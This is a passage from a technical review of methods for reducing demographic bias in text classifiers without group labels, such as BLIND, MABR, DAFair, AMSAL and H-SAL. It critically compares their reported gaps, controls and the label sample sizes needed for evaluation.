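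Orgad and Belinkov also built a version with a demographics detector, which predicts a person's group from the vector and requires demographic labels. The method is otherwise the same, so comparing the two versions shows how much it helps to know each person's group. The table gives the results with BERT. Scrubbing applies only to the biographies.

| Method | Occupation accuracy | Occupation gap | Sentiment accuracy | Sentiment gap |
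|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 86.4% | 0.136 | 77.9% | 0.267 |
| BLIND | 82.6% | 0.137 | 76.1% | 0.240 |
| Demographics detector | 83.4% | 0.122 | 76.2% | 0.124 |
| Scrubbing | 86.3% | 0.123 | – | – |

BLIND did not lower the occupation gap with BERT, but it weakened the correlation between the gaps and each occupation's share of women from 0.81 to 0.69, so the remaining gaps followed the stereotypes less closely. With DeBERTa, the occupation gap fell from 0.134 to 0.123, but this change was not statistically significant.

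On the tweets, BLIND reduced the gap by 10 per cent, while the demographics detector reduced it by 54 per cent. Labels made a large difference here even though the two methods reweight texts with the same formula.

Part of BLIND's small improvement on the tweets may have nothing to do with predicting success. In the control, the detector learned random labels. The full results give this control a gap of 0.253 with BERT, about halfway between ordinary fine-tuning and BLIND, and 0.243 with DeBERTa, the same as BLIND. (The paper's main table gives 0.480 for BERT, which is hard to reconcile with the statement that the control did not differ significantly from ordinary fine-tuning.)

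Probes suggest that BLIND affects group information. As γ increased, gender and race generally became harder to extract from BERT's vectors, although BLIND had no information about either.

### Just Train Twice and MABR

In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) train a first model briefly, collect the training examples it gets wrong, and train a second model on data that repeats those examples several times. They hope the mistakes will include many members of groups that the first model performs poorly on.

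Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues tested this on online comments, grouped by the identity mentioned and whether the comment was toxic. Accuracy in the worst-performing group rose from 57.4 to 69.3 per cent, close to the 69.9 per cent of a method that used group labels throughout training. But they note that simply balancing toxic and non-toxic comments does about as well as the method with group labels, so finding the groups may have contributed little to the improvement.

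The first model's errors indicated group membership only very roughly. They included 96.9 per cent of the worst-served group, but that group made up only 7.8 per cent of the errors, compared with 0.9 per cent of the training data. Just Train Twice also needs group labels on a small validation set to choose its settings. It achieved little on the biographies, leaving the BERT gap at 0.136 in Orgad and Belinkov's experiment.

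*MABR* (Yin, Wang and Ling, 2025) goes further than BLIND by putting a success detector at every layer of the encoder. It flags texts on which the detectors give the main classifier a high score for success, as well as texts that the classifier gets wrong. It then trains the encoder against an adversary at each layer, as in adversarial erasure, but the adversaries predict whether a text was flagged instead of its demographic group.

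With BERT, MABR lowered the occupation gap from 0.135 to 0.101 and the sentiment gap from 0.243 to 0.137. Accuracy fell by only 1.2 points on occupation and 0.5 points on sentiment. RLACE, which used labels, reached a similar sentiment gap of 0.140. Detecting bias at every layer mattered most for occupation, where the gap was 0.128 without it.

These are the best results of any method here that uses no information about the groups, but there are two reasons for caution. Yin and colleagues did not include a control that flagged texts at random, so the adversarial training itself might account for part of the improvement. In the occupation results with BERT, the scores of all five comparison systems on sufficiency, a fairness measure, exactly match those in Orgad and Belinkov's paper, so they may not come from new runs under the same conditions as MABR.

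### What the group names add

MABR reduced the occupation gap by 25 per cent and the sentiment gap by 44 per cent, while DAFair reduced them by 16 and 14 per cent respectively. The figures come from different experiments, so they do not establish that MABR is better. But they undermine the inference that DAFair works because it uses information about the groups, since MABR can achieve at least as large a reduction without it.

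Names still have a practical advantage because they let a developer aim DAFair at gender, while BLIND and MABR act on whatever makes the model's success predictable. DAFair's results on the biographies also varied less across runs, with a standard deviation of 0.32 points, compared with 1.18 for BLIND.

Running DAFair with irrelevant pairs, such as "This biography is about a person born in spring" and "This biography is about a person born in autumn", would test whether the content of the descriptions matters. If the gap fell just as far, the improvement would come from constraining the vectors in general. Iskander and colleagues did not report such a control.

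### Word-list projection and a control with shuffled words

The closest available control comes from *Debiasing Pre-trained Contextualised Embeddings* (Kaneko and Bollegala, 2021), whose method Tokpo and colleagues tested as Context-debias. The method needs a list of gendered words, such as "she" and "man", and a list of words that should be neutral, such as "doctor" and "nurse".

They first average each gendered word's vectors over all the sentences in which it occurs, which gives a vector v(a) for each gendered word a. Fine-tuning then reduces the squared dot product of v(a) with the vector e(t, x) of every neutral word t in its sentence x. A second term keeps the vectors in sentences with gendered words close to those of the original model:

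L = 0.2 Σ (v(a)·e(t, x))² + 0.8 Σ ‖e(w, x) − e_original(w, x)‖²

In the second sum, w stands for every word in those sentences. The method worked best when applied to the vectors of the neutral words at every layer.

This condition is stricter than DAFair's. Suppose "she" has the vector (1, 1) and "he" has (−1, 1). A neutral word at (0, 1) is equally similar to both, so DAFair's penalty would be zero. Word-list projection would still penalise it, because its dot product with each gendered word is 1. Word-list projection therefore also removes what "she" and "he" have in common, such as the fact that both refer to a person.

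In the control, Kaneko and Bollegala shuffled the two lists together and picked gendered and neutral words at random. They measured bias partly with pairs of sentences such as "The nurse bought a car" and "The woman bought a car". Neither sentence implies or contradicts the other, so an unbiased model should label the pair neutral. The table gives the average probability BERT assigned to the neutral label, along with the number of significant results in three gender association tests.

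| Model | Probability of "neutral" | Significant associations, BERT | Significant associations, four other encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.3% | 2 of 3 | 8 of 12 |
| Shuffled words | 85.8% | 1 of 3 | 9 of 12 |
| Correct lists | 87.8% | 2 of 3 | 2 of 12 |

The correct lists clearly mattered for the other four encoders. For BERT, the shuffled lists produced almost two thirds of the improvement on the sentence pairs and left fewer significant associations than the correct lists did. Kaneko and Bollegala conclude that the method is more than a general constraint on the vectors. Most of their evidence supports this, but the BERT results fit it poorly, and BERT is also the model used for DAFair's main results. Even the shuffled lists consisted of gendered and stereotyped words, so the experiment did not test the effect of unrelated words.

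The method lowered average performance on five language tasks from 80.6 to 68.7 for RoBERTa and from 79.2 to 67.5 for ALBERT. The shuffled lists lowered performance by similar amounts, so the loss seems to come from the fine-tuning and not from removing gender. BERT lost only about one point, but in the experiment by Tokpo and colleagues, the method did not narrow BERT's true positive rate gap on the biographies.

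### Telling the model that the group is unknown

Another way to use a group's name is to mention it in the text before computing the vector. *On Debiasing Text Embeddings Through Context Injection* (Uriot, 2024) added "This person's gender is unknown" to sentences stating a person's profession. This method requires no training, so it also works with models that a developer cannot modify.

Uriot tested 19 embedding models with 48 occupations, checking whether each occupation's sentence was closer on average to female words or male words. In the eight models that ranked highest on a general benchmark, 94 to 98 per cent of the occupations were closer to their stereotypical gender, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

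The neutralising sentence rarely worked as intended. Uriot concludes that only three of the 19 models took it into account, mainly for gender. In seven models, it left every occupation closer to the female words, which Uriot calls an "over-compensating effect". That description is doubtful for four of the seven, because every occupation was still closer to the female words when the added sentence was "This person is a man". These four models seem to lean towards the female words largely regardless of the added sentence.

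The better models had no such trouble with definite statements, moving nearly all the occupations towards the female words after "This person is a woman" and towards the male words after "This person is a man". A model can thus represent both groups well without placing "unknown gender" halfway between them. For the second premise, this means that naming an attribute may help the developer find it in the vectors without providing a way to neutralise it.

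Uriot's own remedy for search systems replaces a neutral query about a person with two gendered ones. It first rewrites the query to be about a woman and retrieves a fixed number of passages. It then rewrites the query to be about a man and retrieves every passage that scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring passage from the first search. In a small example, this found all 15 relevant passages, which a neutral query limited to ten results could not do. The procedure needs the names of the groups and a model that responds to them, but it does not change the embeddings.

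### Reweighting texts that mention a group

Researchers can use group names to reduce bias without using the model's vectors to find the groups. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, studied classifiers for abusive comments. In one dataset, 57.4 per cent of the comments containing "gay" were toxic, compared with 9.6 per cent of all comments. A classifier trained on this data may label "She makes me happy to be gay" as abusive because it contains the word "gay".

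Their remedy is to give each training comment a weight that depends on its label y and the identity terms z that it contains:

w = P(y) / P(y | z)

A non-toxic comment containing "gay" has a weight of 0.904 / 0.426, or about 2.12, and a toxic one has a weight of 0.096 / 0.574, or about 0.17. The word appears in 868 comments, of which about 498 are toxic. After weighting, the toxic ones count as 83 comments and the non-toxic ones as 785. The toxic share is then 9.6 per cent, the same as in the whole dataset, so the word "gay" alone no longer helps to predict toxicity.

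Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, these weights recover the loss on an ideal, unbiased dataset. They assume that toxicity in the ideal dataset is independent of which identities a comment mentions, and that the real dataset is a sample of the ideal one in which a comment's chance of selection depends only on its label and its identity terms. The assumption about selection is questionable, because people who attack a group may also write about particular subjects or in a particular style, and reweighting by identity terms would leave those differences in place.

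To measure bias, they used template sentences that differ only in the identity term and added up how far each term's false positive rate was from the overall rate. On the dataset above, reweighting lowered the total for 50 terms from 7.41 to 4.80, or from an average of about 15 percentage points per term to 10. Adding 4,620 comments to balance the data, as an earlier study had done, lowered the total to 5.29. Reweighting only slightly reduced the classifier's AUC on ordinary comments, from 0.960 to 0.956.

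On a dataset of sexist tweets, the corresponding total for false positives fell from 0.147 to 0.057, but AUC on ordinary tweets also fell, from 0.920 to 0.897. Swapping gendered words reduced the differences slightly more than reweighting did. The largest improvement was on a third dataset, from 3.09 to 0.09, but the weights there came from annotations of the identities each text mentioned, so this result does not count as mitigation from group-level knowledge.

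The classifiers used static GloVe vectors, and the weights for the first two datasets depended on word lists, task labels and, in the first, comment length. The method would work just as well if the embeddings encoded nothing about the groups. Scrubbing also doesn't require finding gender in the vectors. In Orgad and Belinkov's experiment, it narrowed the occupation gap about as much as the demographics detector did, with almost no loss of accuracy. Both methods support the conclusion that group-level knowledge can reduce bias, but neither supports the argument's reasoning for it.

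Reweighting by identity terms works only when texts name the groups. A tweet in African American English seldom mentions its author's race, and a biography without pronouns may contain no gendered words.

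## Mitigation from group shares or indirect signals

Shao and colleagues' method, AMSAL, uses only the groups' shares and the text vectors. Other methods rely on an indirect signal for each person, such as a name or a profile, or on a classifier trained on other texts.

### How AMSAL assigns texts to groups

The name stands for assignment-maximization spectral attribute removal. SAL removes the directions that covary most with the group labels. AMSAL has no labels, so it guesses them and improves the guess step by step:

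1. It assigns each text to a group at random.
2. It finds the directions in which the text vectors covary most with the assigned groups.
3. It reassigns each text to the group that best fits its position along those directions, keeping the size of each group within 20 to 30 per cent of its known share.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 up to a hundred times. It does all this from three random starts and keeps the result with the highest score.
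5. It removes the final directions, as SAL does. Alternatively, the developer can use the final assignments as labels for another method, such as INLP.

With two groups coded as 1 and −1 and a single direction u of length 1, the score is

S = Σ zᵢ(u·xᵢ)

where xᵢ is a text's vector, measured from the overall average, and zᵢ is its assigned group. The score is high when the texts in one group lie far along u and those in the other lie far in the opposite direction.

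Suppose a collection contains equal numbers of four kinds of biography, with vectors (3, 1) for women in medicine, (3, −1) for women in technology, (−3, 1) for men in medicine and (−3, −1) for men in technology. Each biography adds 3 to the score if AMSAL splits them by gender and 1 if it splits them by field, so it splits them by gender. If the two numbers in each vector were swapped, AMSAL would split the biographies by field and remove that information instead. Both splits put half the biographies in each group, so the known shares are consistent with both.

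Shao and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the correct pairing of texts and groups very probably scores higher than a random pairing. AMSAL needs a stronger result, because it searches for the highest-scoring pairing, and one that split the texts by field would also score higher than a random one.

### Finding gender in biographies

Shao and colleagues tested AMSAL on 30,000 randomly chosen biographies with an unmodified BERT. They compared it with k-means, which divides vectors into a chosen number of clusters around their averages. The k-means clusters matched the recorded gender with 100 per cent accuracy, and AMSAL's assignments with 85 per cent. With fastText, which produces static embeddings, both methods were about 55 per cent accurate, barely above the share of men in the data.

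The 100 per cent figure is surprisingly high for an algorithm without labels. It also suggests that information about the groups contributed little here, since k-means needs only the number of groups, which is two. AMSAL also used the groups' shares and did worse.

Pronouns probably explain most of this success. Shao and colleagues evidently left gendered words in, because a simple list of such words agreed with the gender labels for more than 96 per cent of their biographies. They did not report a test on the scrubbed biographies of De-Arteaga and colleagues. Even with labels, the RoBERTa probe reached only 68.8 per cent on the scrubbed biographies, so an algorithm without labels would probably do much worse on them than on the full ones.

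The table shows what happened to the occupation classifier after each edit.

| Method | BERT accuracy | BERT gap | fastText accuracy | fastText gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| AMSAL | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| SAL with true labels | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.12 |
| INLP with AMSAL's assignments | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| INLP with k-means clusters | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
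| INLP with true labels | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.09 |

With BERT, INLP reduced the gap by more than half, and it made almost no difference whether the labels were true or guessed. This is one of the few results that support the stronger reading of the argument, but occupation accuracy fell by 11 to 12 points.

Even with true labels, SAL lowered the gap only from 0.20 to 0.18, so finding the groups was not enough to ensure fairness. One likely reason is that SAL equalises only the overall averages of women and men, so female and male surgeons can still have different vectors, as in the earlier example.

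In the fastText results, the first premise held but the second did not. The vectors clearly encoded gender, since both removal methods narrowed the gap considerably when they had true labels. But gender was not the most prominent way to divide the vectors in two, so the methods without labels missed it. Without labels, INLP lowered accuracy by four points and slightly widened the gap.

Shao and colleagues also edited four language models and tested them on CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence is more stereotypical than the other. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model prefers the more stereotypical sentence, so 50 is ideal. For gender in BERT, AMSAL lowered the score from 57.3 to 54.2, and SAL with true labels lowered it to 51.5. For religion, both methods moved the score further from 50 in all four models, so the missing labels cannot be the only problem.

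In another test, AMSAL handled age and gender together. The task was to predict sentiment on a scale from one to five for about 3,000 tweets by 817 users. Each tweet was joined to up to ten others by the same user to strengthen the signal. Unfairness was measured by how much the variability of the errors differed between groups. AMSAL lowered this difference from 0.011 to 0.002 for gender and from 0.031 to 0.026 for age, about as much as SAL did with true labels. Even before mitigation, both differences were small compared with the average error of 0.745.

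### When the method finds the task instead of the group

AMSAL failed on the Twitter dialect data. Shao and colleagues used 30,000 tweets, balanced by dialect and sentiment, and tried to remove dialect while keeping sentiment. The assignments matched dialect with an accuracy of only 0.55 to 0.59, where chance was 0.5, but matched sentiment with an accuracy of 0.74 to 0.76. Without using labels, they recovered sentiment almost as well as a classifier trained on sentiment labels, which reached 0.77. AMSAL therefore removed from the vectors the sentiment information it was meant to keep.

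| Method | Balanced data: accuracy | Balanced data: gap | Unequal shares: F1 | Unequal shares: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| AMSAL | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| SAL with k-means clusters | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| SAL with a few labels | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| SAL with true labels | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| INLP with AMSAL's assignments | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.66 | 0.06 |
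| INLP with true labels | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.00 |

On the balanced data, AMSAL reduced accuracy almost to chance and widened the gap. Dialect labels for 20 per cent of the tweets did not fix this, because the procedure used them only to choose among assignments it had already produced. INLP did no harm with these assignments only because it removed nothing.

The encoder made this failure more likely. The vectors came from DeepMoji, a model trained on the emojis in tweets, and the sentiment labels also came from emojis. Sentiment was therefore prominent in the vectors.

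A better search would not solve the problem, because AMSAL's inputs do not specify which attribute to remove. Suppose one developer wants to remove dialect and keep sentiment, while another wants to remove sentiment and keep dialect. Both would give AMSAL the same tweets and the same shares, 50 per cent and 50 per cent. They would therefore get the same result, apart from random variation, and it would be wrong for at least one of them. With DAFair, the two developers would at least provide different descriptions.

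Shao and colleagues repeated the test on data in which the shares differed, with 80 per cent of the tweets having one sentiment and 50 per cent in each dialect. They report that the problem became much smaller, and conclude that the algorithm could now distinguish dialect from sentiment quite consistently. The results in the table do not support this conclusion. AMSAL lowered the F1 score from 0.66 to 0.49. A classifier that gave every tweet the same label would have scored 0.444, so AMSAL removed about four fifths of the original classifier's advantage over that rule. The gap fell from 0.06 to 0.04, but a classifier that gives every tweet the same label has no gap. With true dialect labels, SAL kept the F1 score at 0.65, so removing dialect did not require this loss.

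The tolerance on group sizes may explain why unequal shares helped so little. If AMSAL allows a deviation of 30 per cent, a group with a known share of half may contain 35 to 65 per cent of the tweets. AMSAL then cannot reproduce an 80–20 sentiment split exactly, but it could put 65 of every 80 positive tweets in one group and everything else in the other, which would still match sentiment for 85 per cent of tweets.

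Shao and colleagues recommend checking whether the assignments match the task labels before removing anything. This check needs no demographic labels and would have detected the failure on the balanced tweets. It would not show whether the assignments had captured some other feature, such as topic or length.

Group shares are more informative when a developer has two collections of text. In *On the Minimal Supervision for Training Any Binary Classifier*, Lu, Niu and colleagues (2018) proved that two unlabelled collections allow an unbiased estimate of an arbitrary two-class classifier's expected loss if the class shares differ between them, but that a single unlabelled collection does not.

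Averages show why the second collection helps. Suppose 60 per cent of the tweets in one collection and 20 per cent in another are in African American English, and that tweets in each dialect are otherwise similar in both collections. If a and s are the average vectors for African American English and Standard American English, then

(0.6a + 0.4s) − (0.2a + 0.8s) = 0.4(a − s)

If two collections of tweets differ only in their shares of each dialect, subtracting one collection's average embedding from the other's gives the direction between the dialects without a label for any tweet. Tweets from two neighbourhoods with different populations might serve this purpose, but the neighbourhoods may also differ in income or in what people discuss, and the direction would then include those differences.

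### Profile texts in place of labels

Shao and colleagues tested H-SAL on four communities of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The task was to predict from a question's title and an answer's text whether other users had rated the answer as helpful. H-SAL relies on people's descriptions of themselves, and many users have an "About me" text, which might mention a university, a home town or a native language.

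H-SAL replaces each group label in SAL's covariance with the vector hᵢ of the author's profile:

C = (1/n) Σ xᵢhᵢᵀ

It then removes the k directions in which answers and profiles covary most. The developer does not have to name any group, and the same edit applies to every attribute.

H-SAL works only if the part of the answer vectors that reveals the attribute also covaries with the profiles. Suppose the first number in an answer's vector depends on the author's country and the second on the author's profession, and the two are unrelated. If profiles mention only professions, H-SAL removes the second number but keeps the first, which still reveals the country.

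Shao and colleagues also give a counterexample based on XOR, in which X is 1 when two yes-or-no variables differ. Suppose 100 users are split evenly between two groups, and a yes-or-no profile feature matches the group for 80 of them. X is then 1 for the other 20, with 10 from each group. The profile is strongly related to the group, yet X covaries with neither. This case does no harm, since X alone reveals nothing about the group, but it shows that answers may not covary with profiles or groups even when profiles and groups are related.

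They derive a condition under which the overlap must exist. In the simplest case, an answer is a single number that has a correlation of a with the profile, and the profile has a correlation of b with the attribute. The correlation between answer and attribute is then at least

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

If a and b are both 0.8, the minimum correlation is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. If both are 0.6, the minimum is −0.28, so the correlation may not be positive. The minimum is above zero only when a² + b² is greater than 1. A minimum above zero guarantees that the answers and the attribute are related, but it doesn't limit how much information about the attribute remains after the edit.

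The table shows the true positive rate gaps in percentage points, averaged over BERT, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. SAL used the true labels, while H-SAL used only the profiles.

| Attribute and community | Original | SAL | H-SAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country, StackOverflow | 11.5 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Country, Mathematics | 9.7 | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| Country, English | 10.1 | 9.8 | 9.4 |
| Reputation on the site, StackOverflow | 8.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
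| Engagement with the site, English | 9.6 | 3.6 | 6.5 |
| Type of display name, SuperUser | 4.1 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Gender, StackOverflow | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Gender, SuperUser | 11.6 | 11.6 | 10.4 |

H-SAL had a smaller gap than SAL, which uses true labels, in 13 of the 20 combinations of attribute and community, and an equal gap in two. However, H-SAL removed 50 directions each time, while SAL removed only about as many as there were groups. When H-SAL removed five directions, it had the smaller gap in 7 of the 20. For reputation and engagement, which have two groups each, SAL then had the smaller gap in all four communities, even though it removed fewer directions. Much of H-SAL's apparent advantage therefore comes from removing more of the vector.

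H-SAL, which makes the larger edit, also lowers accuracy. On Mathematics, accuracy in the country test fell from 61.0 to 57.1 per cent with H-SAL, but only to 60.9 per cent with SAL. Chance was 50 per cent, so H-SAL removed more than a third of the classifier's margin above chance.

The results for gender are too uncertain to show much. On StackOverflow, H-SAL increased a negligible gap of 0.3 points to 1.5 points. SuperUser had a large gap, but its test set included only 188 men and 188 women. If half of each group's answers were helpful, classifying one more helpful answer correctly would change that group's true positive rate by about a point, nearly the size of H-SAL's improvement.

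Shao and colleagues sorted display names into five clusters, and H-SAL had the smallest gap in all four communities. Yet in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and community, a probe trained to predict a user's cluster from the profile was less accurate than always guessing the largest cluster in the test data. The profiles may still contain weak information about the names, but it is hard to see how this could help locate name information better than the true labels did.

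As a control, Shao and colleagues removed 50 random directions, which changed the gaps much less. On StackOverflow, for example, the gap for country fell only from 11.5 to 10.8. Random directions may be a weak control, because H-SAL probably selects directions along which the answers vary a lot, such as topic. Pairing each answer with another user's profile would test more strictly whether the link between author and profile matters.

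### Names as proxies

Names carry information about gender, ethnicity and age, and many datasets include them. Romanov and colleagues represented each person by the average of the static embeddings of their first and last names. When they sorted the names in the biographies into twelve clusters, some contained mostly female or mostly Asian names, so the embeddings captured part of this demographic information.

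They then added a penalty to the training of an occupation classifier. One version compares clusters of names. If the classifier gives the correct answer an average probability of 0.8 for surgeons with names in one cluster and 0.6 for those in another, the penalty for that pair is (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04. The other version penalises the covariance between the name embedding and the probability of the correct answer, calculated within each occupation.

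The classifier needs the names only during training, which is an advantage over guessing a person's gender when making a decision. A woman called Alex benefits from the fairer classifier even though her name does not reveal her gender.

Romanov and colleagues tested the penalties on the biographies and on census records, where the task was to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The table gives the best results for gender in each test.

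| Data | Penalty | True positive rate | Gender gap | Race gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census records | None | 0.795 | 0.299 | 0.120 |
| Census records | Covariance | 0.790 | 0.163 | 0.080 |
| Original biographies | None | 0.788 | 0.173 | 0.051 |
| Original biographies | Clusters | 0.781 | 0.165 | 0.047 |
| Scrubbed biographies | None | 0.785 | 0.111 | 0.049 |
| Scrubbed biographies | Clusters | 0.782 | 0.107 | 0.048 |

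The large improvement on the census records is weak evidence that mitigation works without labels. The records contained no names, so Romanov and colleagues generated names from each person's recorded race and gender. Nearly all of these first names clearly belong to one gender, so they gave the method nearly the same information as the true gender labels.

On the biographies, which came with real names, the penalty lowered the gender gap by only about 5 per cent, while scrubbing alone lowered it by 36 per cent. The race figures are partly circular, because Romanov and colleagues estimated each person's race from the same names they used for mitigation.

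With the stronger penalty, the gender gap fell to 0.05 on the training biographies but stayed much larger on new ones, so poor information about gender was not the main obstacle. For every occupation, the classifier had a weight for each of more than 11,000 words. Romanov and colleagues suggest that this let it satisfy the penalty by adjusting to particular training examples. Dropout and other standard remedies for overfitting helped only in part. Since the classifier used word occurrence, the experiment doesn't show whether the penalty would work better with contextual embeddings.

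### Classifiers transferred from other texts

A developer whose own texts have no gender labels may be able to use labels from other texts. In *Fair Text Classification with Wasserstein Independence*, Leteno, Gourru and colleagues (2023) trained a small network, which they called the "demonic" model, to predict gender from BERT vectors and used it to make an occupation classifier fairer.

One source was the Equity Evaluation Corpus (EEC), a set of 8,640 artificial sentences for sentiment analysis. The other was Marked Personas, a set of 2,700 descriptions of people that a language model wrote. The networks trained on these texts identified gender in real biographies with accuracies of 98.1 and 98.4 per cent. A network trained on labels for 1 per cent of the biographies reached 99.0 per cent.

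The occupation classifier then learns to avoid whatever the gender network detects. Let y be the hidden vector inside the occupation classifier and g the hidden vector inside the gender network for the same biography. Training minimises

L = L_task + βW(p(y, g), p(y)p(g))

W is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into another. Here it compares real pairs of y and g with pairs in which g comes from a random biography. If y and g are independent, shuffling the pairs doesn't change their distribution, so the distance is zero.

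Leteno, Perrot and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations*, extended the method and tested a harder transfer. They deleted gendered words from Marked Personas but left them in the biographies. The gender network's accuracy fell to 75.3 per cent on average and varied greatly between runs. Accuracy rose to 98.0 per cent when they used domain adaptation, adding a penalty that made the network's hidden vectors for the two kinds of text more alike.

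| Training data for the gender network | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy on occupation | Gap × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | – | 82.3% | 14.9 |
| 1% of the biographies | 99.0% | 82.4% | 11.0 |
| EEC | 98.1% | 82.2% | 11.1 |
| Marked Personas | 98.4% | 82.4% | 11.1 |
| Marked Personas without gendered words | 75.3% | 82.5% | 13.2 |
| The same, with domain adaptation | 98.0% | 82.4% | 11.3 |

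Transfer from Marked Personas reduced the gap by about a quarter without lowering accuracy. Labels from the biographies reduced it by almost exactly the same amount. Only four of the nine fully labelled methods that Leteno and colleagues list for comparison had a smaller gap. When they reran DAFair on similar splits of the data, it had a gap of 13.6.

This is the strongest evidence so far that a developer can find a group without labelling any real person. The descriptions in Marked Personas resemble the sentences that ChatGPT wrote for DAFair, but there are thousands instead of twenty. A developer who can name the groups could produce such a collection with any capable language model. As with AMSAL, the biographies still contained pronouns, and nobody has shown that the transfer works on scrubbed ones.

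Domain adaptation probably succeeded for the same reason as k-means. If BERT's vectors for biographies form two well-separated groups, making the two kinds of text more alike may be enough to match the descriptions of women and men to the right groups. This would be less likely to work for scrubbed biographies or for dialect, where the groups overlap more.

The classifier became fairer even though its hidden vectors still encoded gender. A new network could recover gender from them with 96 to 98 per cent accuracy, compared with 98 per cent before mitigation.

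Errors in the predicted labels weaken the method's guarantee. Leteno and colleagues prove that the occupation predictions depend on true gender at most as much as they depend on predicted gender, plus an error term. When dependence is measured with one common distance, this term is four times the gender network's error rate, so it is 0.08 at an error rate of 2 per cent and 1 at 25 per cent. For two groups of equal size, the dependence can never exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing at an error rate of 25 per cent.

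Ignoring uncertain predictions of demographic attributes may help. Kenfack and Kahou (2023), in *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime*, found that using predicted attributes in place of true ones usually gives a worse trade-off between fairness and accuracy. But they also tried applying fairness constraints only to the people whose attributes a classifier could infer with the least uncertainty. In most of their benchmarks, this gave a better trade-off than constraints based on everyone's true attributes.

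Leteno and colleagues found a related benefit in using the gender network's hidden vector instead of its predicted label. Switching to the label raised the gap on the biographies from 11.0 to 12.5. On the tweets, where the network predicted dialect, the gap rose from 8.6 to 35.0. A hidden vector can represent a tweet as only slightly closer to one dialect, and that information is lost when only the label is kept.

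The dialect network, however, was trained on labelled tweets from the same collection. Leteno and colleagues did not test transfer for dialect because they would have needed another dataset with the same attribute. Such a dataset is also harder to generate than descriptions of women and men, since the artificial tweets would have to reproduce how people write.

Even the gender results depended on labels that a developer might not have. Leteno and colleagues chose the method's settings for the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness on a validation set, which required knowing the gender of the people in it. They also report the gender network's accuracy after domain adaptation at the point where it performed best on the biographies, a point that a developer could not have identified without gender labels.

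## Checking a method when group labels are missing

Leteno and colleagues needed gender labels to choose settings, and missing labels also make it harder to check whether a classifier became fairer. A developer can train a classifier with DAFair, BLIND or AMSAL without knowing anyone's group, but calculating a true positive rate gap requires knowing who belongs to each of the two groups it compares. Researchers calculated every published gap for these methods with labels that a developer may not have.

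### Choosing settings by accuracy alone

Most mitigation methods have a setting that controls how strongly they act. With group labels, a developer can try several values and compare the gaps between groups. To do without labels, Orgad and Belinkov used only accuracy to choose the settings for BLIND. They tried 20 combinations of γ, which controls the strength of BLIND's reweighting, and a temperature, which softens the detector's predictions. They chose the most aggressive combination that kept at least 95 per cent of the best accuracy. Iskander and colleagues adapted the rule for DAFair, choosing the largest penalty weight that kept accuracy above 97 per cent of the original.

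The rule assumes that a stronger setting produces a smaller gap. Orgad and Belinkov based this assumption on charts of accuracy and bias across all the settings, which they needed group labels to draw. They also used group labels to balance the validation data, so that each class had the same mix of groups. Using gender as a shortcut improves a classifier's accuracy less on balanced data than on ordinary data, so a fairer classifier compares better on balanced data. A developer with unbalanced data might therefore end up with a weaker setting.

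The rule also cannot detect a failure. If the best accuracy on the biographies is 86.4 per cent, any model above about 82.1 per cent passes. BLIND with BERT just passed, at 82.6 per cent, but did not reduce the gap. Without group labels, a developer would have seen only the lower accuracy and might have accepted the loss, believing the classifier was fairer.

DAFair also requires choosing pairs of descriptions. Iskander and colleagues had no labelled validation set for picking the best pairs, so they drew four of the ten at random. This reduces the damage from one badly worded pair, but it doesn't test whether the ten pairs suit the task.

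Both papers recommend collecting a small validation set with group labels. Orgad and Belinkov add that mitigation can create false confidence, and that the risk is greater without demographic data because any remaining bias is harder to discover.

### How many labels a check needs

Iskander and colleagues trained DAFair without gender labels but tested it on a quarter of their 394,000 biographies, or about 98,500 labelled people. A small validation set would be much less precise. Suppose it contains 100 female and 100 male surgeons, and the classifier recognises about 80 per cent of each. The standard error of the gap is

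√(0.8 × 0.2 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 0.057

The 95 per cent margin of error is then about ±0.11, nearly as large as the gaps in most of the biography experiments. Reducing the margin to ±0.02 would take about 3,100 surgeons of each gender.

Small samples also inflate the root mean square, because squaring turns random differences in either direction into positive numbers. With 100 women and 100 men in each of the 28 occupations, a perfectly fair classifier would still have a measured gap of about 0.057. Comparing two classifiers on the same people is more precise, since they share many of their errors. Even so, a few hundred labels are enough to detect a large gap, but too few to confirm an improvement of two points, roughly what DAFair achieved on the biographies.

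Training seems to require fewer group labels than testing. Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji kept the labels for only 3 per cent of a set of census records, about 1,465 of 48,842 people, and used them to train the classifier that inferred everyone else's group. Fairness stayed about the same and accuracy fell slightly. They expect this to work only if the other information in the records predicts group membership well.

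Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, hid different shares of the race and sex labels in US census survey data from five training methods, then checked whether an audit would still recommend the same one. The recommendation changed in 37.3 per cent of cases. With all the labels available, rerunning the audit with a different random seed changed it in 53.8 per cent. The reruns also drew different people, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but hiding labels from training did not seem to affect the recommendation much. However, Tomar always used the true labels to compare the methods, so the experiment does not show that an audit can work without them.

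### When inferred labels replace true ones

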